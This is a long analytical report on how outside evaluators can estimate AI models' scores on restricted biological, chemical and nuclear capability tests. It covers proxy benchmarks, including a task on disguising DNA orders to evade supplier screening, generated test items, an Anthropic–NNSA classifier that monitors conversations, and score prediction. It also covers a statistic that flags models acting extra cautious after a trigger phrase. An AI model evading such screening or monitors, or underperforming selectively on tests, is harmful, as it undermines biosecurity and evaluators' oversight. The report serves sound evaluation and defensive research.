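Both rebuilding teams had a large advantage over an outside evaluator because they could read the original items. They could match the difficulty, format and mix of topics, but ImageNet scores still shifted by more than ten points. Someone who has only a short description of a restricted test should expect a worse match.

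### Textbook knowledge and practical skill

The main objection to proxy tests is that they measure textbook knowledge, while would-be attackers are more likely to fail for lack of practical skill. A person can know every reagent in a procedure and still ruin it by handling the cells badly. Li and colleagues partly agree, writing that a model with a high WMDP score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

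They also think that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, and this is the best argument for proxies. A low score can help rule out a capability even if a high score proves little. This works only if the proxy is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it.

OpenAI relied on this kind of argument when it released o1-preview in September 2024. It claimed that the model could not give novices meaningfully better help with making a biological or chemical weapon, because this takes hands-on laboratory skill, and it cited three multiple-choice tests as early indicators. None of them clearly met both conditions. ProtocolQA is probably easier than coaching a novice, but o1-preview scored 81% on it, slightly above the experts. On a private test of unpublished laboratory know-how, a near-final version of the model scored 69%, and OpenAI gave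 no expert score. On the third test, which covers planning complex DNA cloning experiments, the same version scored clearly below experts, at 39% against 60%. But the cloning problems may well be harder than anything a novice would need to solve, and the experts had used specialized software.

A low score can also mislead because it usually measures the model working alone. In an OpenAI test with long-form biology questions, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% when they could also use GPT-4o. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o alone scored about zero. The questions or grading may have changed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a person who can break a problem into parts and ask follow-up questions may get much more out of a model than its test score implies.

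The argument from low scores is of little use for the strongest models of 2026, because they no longer fail many of these tests. SecureBio built ABC-Bench to measure something closer to practical skill. Liu and colleagues point out that question-and-answer tests have shown that models have expert-level knowledge, but not whether they can use it in multi-step work that requires tools. Their benchmark gives the model software tools and three tasks: designing DNA fragments for assembly, disguising a DNA order so that a supplier's safety screening misses it, and writing code that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA.

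Every model Liu and colleagues tested beat the median human expert on every task for which the model had a score. The experts, who were mostly biologists with doctorates and had up to five hours per task, averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both got perfect scores on the robot task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, since the tasks were coding problems and biologists would normally use dedicated design tools. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can do most of the work by writing code, so the benchmark provides little evidence about handling living material.

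In a real laboratory, an older model, o4-mini-high, also wrote code for a robot in three separate experiments, and the DNA was assembled correctly each time. A person ran the code and passed any error messages back to the model, which usually fixed the problem at once. The model had done worse in simulation, perhaps because it didn't always check its own work there. The simulation therefore underestimated the model's practical performance, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Three experiments with one simple procedure don't show how common such errors are.

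The benchmark also allows a small test of substitution, because fragment design is a less hazardous task related to evading the screening. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% and 94% on fragment design, but 39% and 78% on screening evasion. An evaluator who used only the milder task would have seen almost no difference between the two models. Liu and colleagues suggest that models are good at applying published methods and worse at problems without a published solution, like the screening task. If so, proxies built from established knowledge will tend to miss differences in how well models solve new problems.

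### Ordinary science questions as a proxy

An easier option is to use ordinary science questions, and *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) provides some recent evidence on how well this works. FUSE is a framework for testing how far a model could help someone without expertise cause chemical or biological harm. It scores a model's knowledge separately from its resistance to manipulation and from how usable its harmful answers are. Jin and colleagues ran it on 12 commercial models. The knowledge part has 3,773 multiple-choice questions from public sources, including a Chinese college-entrance examination, and only 304 of them concern specific hazards.

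Scoring the models on those 304 questions alone gave nearly the same ranking as the full set, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93. Accuracy was 3.8 points lower on average and up to 7.3 points lower for individual models. The 304 questions made up only 8% of the full set, so the overlap can't account for much of the agreement. This is better evidence than the WMDP check because it covers 12 models at their natural levels of ability. But the hazard-specific questions were public and multiple-choice too, and 265 of them were about chemistry, so the result is weak evidence about biology or a custodian's restricted items.

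The agreement was also weaker at the top. GPT-5.5 led on the full set and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the hazard-specific questions, by 1.3 points, well within the margin of error. DeepSeek came only sixth on chemistry as a whole, so the number of chemistry questions doesn't explain its rise, but filtering might. FUSE counts an empty reply as a wrong answer, and in another part of the evaluation GPT-5.5 and three of the Claude models often returned empty replies, apparently because a filter had removed the response. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost never did. If the same filters blocked some of the hazard-specific questions, DeepSeek could have come first even if its rivals were able to answer just as many.

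Knowledge scores were a much poorer guide to how usable a model's harmful answers were (correlation 0.47, 95% interval −0.22 to 0.85). GPT-3.5-Turbo got 44% of the chemistry questions right and GPT-5.5 got 80%, yet their harmful answers averaged 70 and 73 on a 100-point usability scale. The two models seem unlikely to be that close in practice, and the grader, another language model called GPT-4o-mini, may have been inaccurate. Three human experts who graded 50 of the responses gave scores 18 points lower on average, and their ranking correlated with GPT-4o-mini's at only 0.63.

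## Can test items be generated from a description of the restricted test?

A custodian who cannot share restricted items may still be able to describe them. The description, or specification, could list the test's topics, skills, question format and number of items, and how well human experts did. An outside evaluator can then produce new items that fit the specification, usually with a language model doing most of the writing. These items should match the restricted test more closely than a general proxy such as WMDP, which Li and colleagues did not model on any one test.

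### From specification to items

For a test like the one on faulty laboratory protocols, the specification might require 100 free-text items with one planted error each, 40 of them about purification, 30 about growing cells and 30 about measurement. It might also include the average score of trained biologists, 75. The evaluator gives a language model public protocols on these topics and asks it to plant an error in each and write the question, a reference answer and a rubric.

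Many of the first items will be faulty. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo rebuild two reading tests, CondaQA (reasoning about negation) and DROP (reasoning about quantities), from Wikipedia passages in the originals. With early prompts, fewer than half of the questions followed the original guidelines. Results improved when GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions per passage and further model calls rejected any that broke a rule, for instance by requiring outside knowledge. With the final DROP prompt, all 16 questions in a small trial were valid, but only 89% were in a sample of 100. The final share of valid questions for CondaQA was 73%.

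Software can remove most near-duplicates. *YourBench* (2025), an open-source tool that writes test questions from documents, turns each question into a vector, groups the questions whose vectors are very similar, and keeps one from each group. It also requires a quotation to support each answer and drops the question if the quotation doesn't closely match the source text. Human annotators still found about 15% of the remaining questions invalid.

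Experts therefore have to check whatever the filters leave. Ideally they would answer each question before seeing the reference answer, because a plausible wrong answer is easy to approve. They also need to remove hazardous items and look for topics the generator missed. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, used 542 prompts that fifteen experts with doctorates wrote by hand and put through three rounds of review. The team also searched the set for missing topics and wrote more prompts to fill the gaps. This step would be just as useful for generated items, because generating more questions doesn't necessarily improve coverage, the share of the cases in the real test that the synthetic items also represent.

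The final step is to match difficulty. If biologists average 85 on the new items instead of 75, the evaluator can replace some of the easy ones. But a faulty item looks hard, because nearly everyone gets it "wrong". If 20 of 200 items have bad reference answers and the evaluator keeps the hardest 50, up to 40% of the final test could be faulty. Experts should therefore recheck the selected items. Even if the biologists' average matches, the models' average may not, because models may get different items wrong.

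### A threat schema as the specification

An evaluator without a custodian's description can start from an account of what an attacker would have to do. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) divides a bacterial attack into nine categories of activity, such as production and delivery, and 27 narrower elements. Ten biosecurity experts commented on this schema and then identified 117 tasks that an attacker would need or want to carry out. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 questions an attacker might ask while carrying out these tasks. Ackerman and colleagues included non-experts because they think low-skilled attackers are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help.

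The researchers discarded questions that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, merged equivalent ones, and set aside those about terrorism in general. This left 1,361 questions to turn into prompts. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts through web-based prompt writing, red-teaming and a search of existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates, poor prompts, and prompts that would not show whether a model gives more help than existing sources. The remaining 1,010 form the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, or B3.

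Because every prompt belongs to a task, an evaluator can see which parts of an attack a model helps with. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of a model that fails three-quarters of a test, but whose correct answers together provide fairly complete instructions for one weapons task. Its 25% score would make it look harmless. Evaluators would also miss this danger if they used a test generated from a specification that lists only topics and proportions.

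Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tried B3 on an open model whose name they withheld. Fifteen experts rated 942 responses for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them. The team felt able to name real pathogens in B3 because it has no reference answers, which makes it less hazardous. They argue that harmless substitutes could mislead. There is less public information about laboratory work with the plague bacterium than with *E. coli*, but more about its history as a weapon, so a model could know more or less about plague than a substitute would suggest. Another version of B3 has a placeholder for the bacterium's name, so an outsider could give that version to a custodian, who would fill in the names privately.

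B3 also takes a lot of expert time because, without reference answers, experts have to grade every new model's responses. Each expert in the pilot had roughly 200 to 400 responses to rate. The pilot covered only one model, so it cannot show whether B3 would rank models in the same order as a restricted test.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile, built a classifier that sorts conversations with Claude into concerning and harmless ones, using a specification from the NNSA. NNSA staff first spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote the specification, a list of indicators that separate possible weapons work from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic.

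Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked the classifier's scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. Synthetic prompts let them test the classifier without the agency releasing classified information or Anthropic releasing its users' conversations.

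In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since every error was a miss, about 73% of the prompts must have been concerning. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning, and the classifier missed about 11 of them.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80, but would raise 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. The score may also be somewhat optimistic because Anthropic had refined the classifier using feedback on similar prompts.

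When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of real Claude traffic, it produced some false alarms, flagging conversations that were only about current events during a period of news about the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic prompts were clear examples, while real conversations are often ambiguous. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier works well on real traffic but does not report its detection or false-alarm rate on that traffic. The detection rate would be hard to measure, since someone would have to find the concerning conversations that the classifier missed.

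None of this measures what Claude knows about nuclear weapons, because the classifier could recognize a weapons question that Claude is unable to answer. A capability test also needs reference answers, which are much harder for a custodian to check publicly. The NNSA reveals very little when it confirms that a prompt is concerning, but confirming that a technical answer is correct could disclose the information it is trying to protect. The agency could probably describe the topics and approve the questions for a capability test in the same way, but people with clearances would have to grade the answers.

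### Do regenerated tests give the same scores?

Researchers can answer this question for public tests by running the original and a regenerated version side by side. *YourBench* regenerated seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each, for under $15 in total, and gave both versions to eight models. Both versions ranked the models in the same order by average score over the seven subjects (a Spearman correlation of 1). But the correlation was only 0.30 across the 56 individual pairs of subject and model.

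Much of the disagreement comes from changes in difficulty, which varied greatly by subject. The averages below are for all eight models.

| Subject | Original MMLU | Regenerated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 83% | 48% | −36 points |
| World religions | 81% | 53% | −28 points |
| Astronomy | 75% | 67% | −9 points |
| Virology | 51% | 58% | +6 points |

Seven of the eight models scored higher on the regenerated virology questions than on the originals, and most also scored higher on anatomy and nutrition, although *YourBench* describes its questions as consistently harder. The models rank in nearly the same order on both versions of the virology questions, with a correlation of about 0.92. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is best at virology could therefore use the regenerated questions.

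Generated items would be a poor guide to a model's capability profile, its set of scores across several domains. All eight models scored higher on social science than on virology in the original test, and this order was reversed for all eight in the regenerated one. If an evaluator generated separate biology and chemistry tests to find out where a model is most dangerous, the results could likewise rank the two domains in the wrong order.

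The perfect ranking is also partly luck. Averaging the subject scores puts Qwen1 72B only 0.2 points ahead of Qwen2.5 7B on the regenerated questions, and each average has a standard error of about one point. Some of the printed averages in the paper's results table don't match the subject scores beside them, and ranking by the printed averages would swap the two models.

Gill and colleagues got mixed results from their rebuilt reading tests. On DROP, all five models they tested scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions, and their ranking stayed the same. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last place on the original questions to first on the generated ones. Rahmani (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, studied generated tests for search engines and found that the bias could be significant for absolute scores but might matter less for comparisons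 between systems. The DROP result fits that finding, but the CondaQA result shows that an evaluator can't rely on generated questions to preserve rankings.

The generated questions may have been easier partly because of GPT-4 Turbo's style. In blind comparisons with human-written questions, researchers often preferred the generated ones, probably because they were simpler and followed the guidelines more strictly. For CondaQA, people had written longer questions and interpreted the guidelines more freely. So expert approval is good evidence that an item is valid, but weak evidence that it is as hard as the original.

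Models differ in how valid and varied their generated questions are. In the *YourBench* tests, o3-mini had the highest share of valid questions, at 96%, but the least variety, while Qwen2.5 32B had the most variety but only 81% valid questions. *YourBench* combines questions from several models so that no single model's tendencies shape the whole test.

Combining generators doesn't fill gaps that they all share. A model that can't describe a technique accurately is unlikely to write a good question about it or to detect an error in its own reference answer. Source documents, which *YourBench* relies on, can fill some of these gaps, but the best documents for a restricted weapons test may also be restricted. Generated items will therefore probably be weakest on the most hazardous material, where WMDP is also weakest.

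### Synthetic tasks for agents

Many newer evaluations give a model tools and let it work through several steps, so a synthetic version has to match the steps as well as the questions. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compare synthetic tasks with real ones for such agents. It uses three public benchmarks as the real data: 225 tasks about recommending tourist attractions (T1), 200 about jobs such as file handling and travel booking (BFCL), and 260 about planning (ACP).

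They then made synthetic versions with known defects. In one, they masked between 10% and 90% of the words in the instructions and had a language model fill in the blanks. In another, they repeated a single task many times, and in a third, they swapped in wrong tool calls or outputs. They also generated tasks from scratch, both by showing a model up to five real examples and by using NVIDIA's commercial tool NeMo.

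*SynAE* has three groups of measures, covering validity, diversity and fidelity. Validity is the share of tasks whose reference tool calls or outputs do what the instructions ask. By default, a language model judges this. Diversity is how much the tasks differ from one another. One diversity measure, the Vendi score, ranges from 1 if all the tasks are identical to the number of tasks if no two are at all alike. The fidelity measures include precision and recall. Precision is the share of synthetic tasks that closely resemble a real one. Recall, a rough measure of coverage, is the share of real tasks that closely resemble a synthetic one.

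The defects affected these measures differently. As Wang and colleagues masked more of T1, precision fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0, but recall stayed above 0.7 and diversity rose. When they repeated one task, precision stayed close to 1 but recall for the outputs fell sharply. An evaluator who measured only precision would have missed the repetition, and measuring only diversity would have made masking look like an improvement.

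The agents' rankings were also an unreliable sign of whether the synthetic tasks matched the real ones. With heavy masking, the synthetic tasks called for noticeably different sequences of tools from the real ones, but the three test agents still ranked in much the same order. Wang and colleagues explain that stronger models still beat weaker ones on the changed tasks. The agents ran on models with about 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters, so even a poor test might have ranked them correctly.

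In a case study, Wang and colleagues removed most of the T1 tasks about certain kinds of attraction, then tried to restore the balance. Swapping keywords in the remaining tasks raised the diversity score from 0.48 to 0.65, against 0.72 for the full data, but lowered validity from 1.0 to 0.82. For example, a request for sporting attractions might be followed by a question about museums or concerts. With GPT-4o-mini as its generator, NeMo scored higher on both diversity (0.70) and validity (0.99), and reached 0.94 for fidelity. Fidelity depended heavily on the generator and was only 0.71 with a small Llama model.

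An outside evaluator could calculate validity and diversity for a synthetic version of a restricted test, but only the custodian could calculate fidelity. Repeated feedback from the custodian would let the evaluator improve the synthetic tasks, but would also gradually reveal more about the restricted ones.

### Leaks and hazardous items

A more detailed specification should lead to closer matches, but it also reveals more. Ackerman and colleagues published their nine categories and 27 elements because they judged them too general to help anyone. They restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users, since an attacker might use it as a "blueprint". Yet an outsider would most want that list to write realistic prompts. A custodian could compromise by naming skills, formats and proportions but leaving out the sequence of steps, though the generated items would then match the restricted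 test less closely.

A detailed specification could also help a developer train a model for the test. An evaluator can partly counter this by generating fresh items for each new model.

Generated items can be as hazardous as the ones they replace. An accurate question with an accurate answer is equally useful to an attacker whether a government scientist or a language model wrote it. Starting from public material doesn't prevent this. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) draws on documents such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the EU AI Act to define eight categories of risk, and describes its biological design tasks as "genuinely hazardous". Two computational biologists led that work and used language models only as assistants. For nuclear weapons there is also a legal problem, because an evaluator could produce material restricted under the Atomic Energy Act without having seen any.

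Liu and colleagues recommend that biosecurity tests measure abilities an attacker could use but contain as little hazardous information as possible. For generated items, this could mean leaving out the reference answers, as B3 does, or deleting the most dangerous questions. Deleting those questions makes the test safer but, as with WMDP, leaves the most dangerous knowledge untested. An evaluator who keeps the dangerous items but withholds them from the public becomes another custodian, and other outsiders would have no more access to the new test than to the original.

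## Can restricted scores be predicted from other scores?

Models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on others, so an outside evaluator can estimate a model's restricted score from its scores on other tests. Suppose the average model scores 60 on a public science test and 40 on a restricted biology test, and a new model scores 70 on the public test. A first guess for its restricted score is 50, also 10 points above average. The evaluator can make this guess only if the restricted test's custodian discloses the average of 40.

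### Filling gaps in a table of scores

Matrix completion makes this kind of guess for many models and tests at once. Each model has a row in a table, each test has a column, and a program fills the empty cells using patterns in the full ones. BenchPress, the program introduced in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, uses a table of 84 models and 133 public benchmarks, collected in May 2026. Of its 11,172 cells, 2,604 (23.3%) contain a published score.

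BenchPress predicts each missing score as the sum of four parts:

predicted score = overall average + model's offset + test's offset + interaction

If the overall average is 55, the new model usually scores 10 points above it, and scores on the restricted test are usually 15 points below it, then the first three parts give 55 + 10 − 15 = 50. The interaction allows for a model being better suited to some tests than others. BenchPress estimates two numbers for each model and two for each test, multiplies each model number by the matching test number, and adds the products. If the model's numbers are 0.5 and 2 and the test's are 2 and 1.5, the interaction is 1 + 3 = 4, so the prediction is 54. For tests marked out of 100, BenchPress first converts each score *s* to log(s / (100 − s)) and standardizes each column, then converts the prediction back. The log conversion spreads out scores near 0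 and 100, where models bunch together.

Two numbers are enough because the scores vary mainly along two dimensions. When the researchers hid known scores and predicted them from the rest, using two dimensions gave the lowest error, and adding more increased it. Two dimensions also explained over 90% of the variation in complete blocks of the table, although these blocks were small (one had 13 benchmarks but only six models). The first dimension is general capability, and higher values go with higher scores on all 133 benchmarks. The second separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web research towards the other.

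CyberGym, a computer-security benchmark, is at the mathematics end of the second dimension rather than the coding end. So a test's subject may be a poor guide to which other tests will predict its scores. Hiding the benchmarks whose scores correlated most closely with the target's, whatever their subject, increased BenchPress's error, but hiding every benchmark in the target's category made no detectable difference.

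### How large the errors are

With half of each model's scores hidden, BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points, so half of its predictions were off by more than that. An error of this size could change the decision in the earlier example, where a model scored 71 against a threshold of 75. The researchers chose the median because a few large misses would have dominated the mean. That choice is reasonable for someone deciding which benchmarks to skip, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation the large misses matter most. The error also varied about 40-fold between models.

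The researchers also predicted the scores of 27 newer models from a table containing only models released before them. The median error was 9.2 points when they gave BenchPress one of the new model's scores, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the prediction error, because they count the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and BenchPress is given ten, the median of all 25 errors is the third-smallest of the 15 errors on the scores it predicted.

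BenchPress can't reliably predict a model's scores when no other model in the table has a similar pattern of scores. Its prediction error for a model rose when the researchers removed that model's closest matches. A benchmark's scores are also harder to predict when it has few of them, and the researchers left out any benchmark with fewer than eight. A custodian who disclosed three scores on a restricted benchmark would therefore not give BenchPress enough data.

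The program can give some warning of a bad prediction. A second model estimates the risk of error from how much data supports the prediction and how much several prediction methods disagree. For the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated risk, the median error was 1.8 points. Predictions for a restricted test with only a handful of disclosed scores would probably be among the riskiest.

An evaluator could also ask a language model to predict a score. Given the scores of five similar models and the real names of the model and benchmark, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.5 points, better than BenchPress. Without the names, its median error was 4.7 points. Part of the advantage may have come from memorized published results, which would not help predict an unpublished score.

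### Item response theory

BenchPress uses only total scores. Item response theory goes down to single items, and in its usual form gives the probability that a model succeeds on an item as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With an ability of 1, a difficulty of 1.5 and a discrimination of 1.2, −a(θ − b) is 0.6, exp(0.6) is about 1.82, and P is 1 / (1 + 1.82), or about 35%.

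The expected score on a test is the average of these probabilities. If the same test also had an item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 (73% for this model) and another with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1 (50%), the model's expected score would be about 53%. This calculation doesn't use the text of the items, so a custodian could publish the difficulty and discrimination of every restricted item, and these numbers would be almost useless to an attacker.

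Ability has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to whole benchmarks, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, it gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. It also dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because models that have taken many of the same tests are needed to put those tests on a common scale.

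A custodian and an outside evaluator who analyse their tests separately will get different scales. Suppose the evaluator's scale is one unit lower, so the model with an ability of 1 on the custodian's scale has an ability of 0 on the evaluator's. Combining that ability of 0 with a difficulty of 1.5 on the custodian's scale gives a success probability of 14% instead of 35%.

To convert between the scales, the evaluator needs either questions that appear in both tests (linking items) or several models that have taken both (linking models). With linking items, the custodian gives past models some public questions along with the restricted ones and analyses all the answers together. The evaluator can then run the public questions on a new model and estimate its ability on the custodian's scale. With linking models, the evaluator finds the shift and stretch that best match the models' abilities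 on one scale to their abilities on the other.

| What the custodian releases | What the evaluator can do with it | What the evaluator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Past models' total scores | Add the restricted test to a table like BenchPress's | Public scores for the same models |
| Difficulty and discrimination of each restricted item | Predict a score from a model's ability | Linking items or linking models |
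| The same numbers for restricted and public items, analysed together | Run the public items on a new model and predict its restricted score | Evidence that both sets measure the same ability |

Model reports already contain some total scores, but these aren't fully comparable. Different test software alone can shift a benchmark score by more than five points, according to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. A custodian who ran all the past models the same way could give outsiders much more comparable scores.

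### Shortening a test the model can take

Most research on item response theory for language models aims instead to save money by running fewer questions. As with the shortened tests described earlier, the new model still answers some of the real items, so only a custodian could use these methods on a restricted test. Their accuracy in this setting is little evidence of how well they would predict a model's score on a test it has never taken.

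Two studies from 2026 applied the theory to safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from up to 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Most of the benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, others measure truthfulness or needless refusal of harmless requests, and none tests dangerous capability.

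They built a 25-item test for each of the three traits they found. They chose the items and estimated the parameters using three-quarters of the models, then tried to recover the full scores of the remaining quarter, and repeated this with 20 random splits. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the errors below are root mean square errors, which give large misses extra weight.

| Trait | 25 chosen items | 25 random items |
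|---|---|---|
| Strictness of refusals | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Handling of harm that depends on context | 0.065 | 0.067 |

They also tried adaptive testing, which picks each question based on the model's previous answers. With ten questions, adaptive testing estimated scores on three of the benchmarks with 18–34% less error than random selection. With 50 questions, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight.

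Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, studied six benchmarks, including the 1,273-question biology part of WMDP, the public proxy test described earlier. For that part they used results from 29 models. In each trial they held out ten models and estimated the item parameters from the other 19. The held-out models' ranking on 78 adaptively chosen questions had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with their ranking on the full test. The correlation was 0.86 with 78 random questions, so adaptive selection helped only a little. The paper reports rankings but not score errors for held-out models, so the result doesn't show whether the short test would put a model on the right side of a threshold.

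Both studies also give reasons to be careful with published item parameters. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that a question's difficulty and discrimination depend on the models used to estimate them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the parameters for AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, separately on two halves of their models. The 25 most discriminating items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. A custodian who has tested only a dozen models would probably get much less stable estimates.

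Another way to shorten a test is to compare the text of models' answers. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, turn each model's answers into vectors and estimate a new model's score from the scores of models that answered similarly. On a medical exam, with the new model's whole family left out of the data, this method had an average error of 6.6 points after 16 questions, compared with 8.7 for simply scoring those questions. On a mathematics test, it did worse than simple scoring once there were 64 questions, with an error of 7.0 points against 3.9. For a restricted test, the method would also require the custodian to store and compare old models' answers, which may be as hazardous as the reference answers.

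Helm and colleagues compare their method with simply predicting that a new model will get the average score of the other models. The same comparison would be useful for any prediction of a restricted score. On the medical exam, predicting the average gave an error of 13.1 points. Their method had an error of 11.7 points after one question, so almost all of its accuracy at that stage came from knowing how models usually do.

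### Public and private questions from one benchmark

A benchmark with public and private parts is a closer parallel to the outside evaluator's problem. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a set of 820 reasoning problems written for Meta, of which 615 are now public and 205 remain private. One problem is the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, with weight limits that rule out the textbook solution. None of the models tested could have trained on the problems, because all 820 were private until after the tests.

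Patel and colleagues estimated ability separately from the public and private problems for 47 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how long it reasons. The correlation between the two estimates was about 0.97. The median gap between them was about 0.13 units, and 5% of the gaps were larger than about 0.45. On an item with a discrimination of 1 that a model gets right 50% of the time, a gap of 0.13 would change its chance of success to 53%, and a gap of 0.45 would change it to 61%. The configurations spanned about three units, so the public problems gave a good idea of where a model stood on the private ones, but they couldn't reliably separate models of similar ability.

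The gaps also seem larger than chance would explain. If the paper's error bars are right, chance alone would produce a median gap of about 0.04. Some models may be better at one set of problems than the other. The error bars may also be too narrow, since they appear to be calculated as if five automatic graders' scores for the same answer were independent evidence.

This is close to a best case for prediction. The same project wrote both sets to the same guidelines, balanced them, and estimated all the item parameters together, so the scales matched from the start. When Patel and colleagues left a configuration out of the parameter estimation, its estimated ability changed by at most 0.063 units. However, the data often still included the same model with other reasoning settings, so this was an easier test than predicting a new model. The problems also need little specialist knowledge, and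 a restricted virology test could differ from public questions in ways that these two sets do not differ from each other.

### Predicting the hard end of biology

The choice of public questions is especially important in biology because strong models now answer many of them correctly. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), used item response theory to identify new AI capabilities. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, though a set of harder tasks still does. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks.

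Easy questions are a poor basis for prediction. Under the formula, models with abilities of 4 and 5 have a 99.2% and a 99.8% chance of success on an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.2. A test made of such items would need thousands of questions to distinguish the two models. On an item with a difficulty of 5 and the same discrimination, their chances are 23% and 50%. Two models with nearly equal public scores could therefore get very different scores on a restricted test that consists mostly of hard items.

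Using harder public questions helps, but their difficulty is uncertain until some models get them right. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them. Nearly all the scores were on the flat bottom of the curve, which gives little information about where it will start to rise. The same could happen with a restricted test that every past model failed. An evaluator who relied on its published difficulties would expect the next model to fail, and could miss the first model that passed.

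### When general ability is a poor guide

All these methods assume that a new model's strengths will follow patterns found in older ones. Even if general ability explains past scores very well, it may not predict a sudden change in one subject. Suppose a developer trains a model of average ability intensively in virology. Its public scores in mathematics, coding and general science would hardly change, so its predicted virology score would hardly change either. BenchPress's second dimension wouldn't help unless earlier models in the table had specialized in a similar way.

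Ordinary commercial models already differ somewhat in this way. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They call this weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths. Deliberate training on a narrow, dangerous subject could plausibly produce a larger gap, which would make the prediction too low.

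Filtering biology out of the training data would make the prediction too high. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 found a similar pattern of strong reasoning with "blind spots on dual-use topics", though filtering isn't the only possible cause. An overestimate may lead to unnecessary safeguards. It would also hide whether the filtering had worked, which a regulator might want to know.

Refusals are a separate problem because they don't follow general ability. In the analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one dimension explained only 47% of the differences between models on the safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%. How strictly a model refused was almost unrelated to how truthful it was (correlation 0.01). If a custodian counts refusals as failures, general test scores can predict only the part of the restricted score that depends on knowledge. The evaluator should predict a score obtained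 with safeguards off, or estimate the refusal rate separately.

A model's answers can sometimes show that a prediction is unreliable. Under item response theory, a model that gets hard items right should rarely fail easy ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a statistic that measures how improbable a model's pattern of answers is, given its ability. They told models to be extremely cautious during testing, either throughout or only in some cases. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged 90% of runs where the model was extra cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% where it was extra cautious only after a trigger phrase. It flagged 35% of runs where the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary one with a different ability.

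This check covers only questions the model has answered. A model with special training in virology could have a normal pattern on mathematics and coding questions, so the evaluator should include public biology questions as close as possible to the restricted subject. If those scores are much higher than the general scores predict, the model has probably specialized, and the estimate of its restricted score is likely too low.

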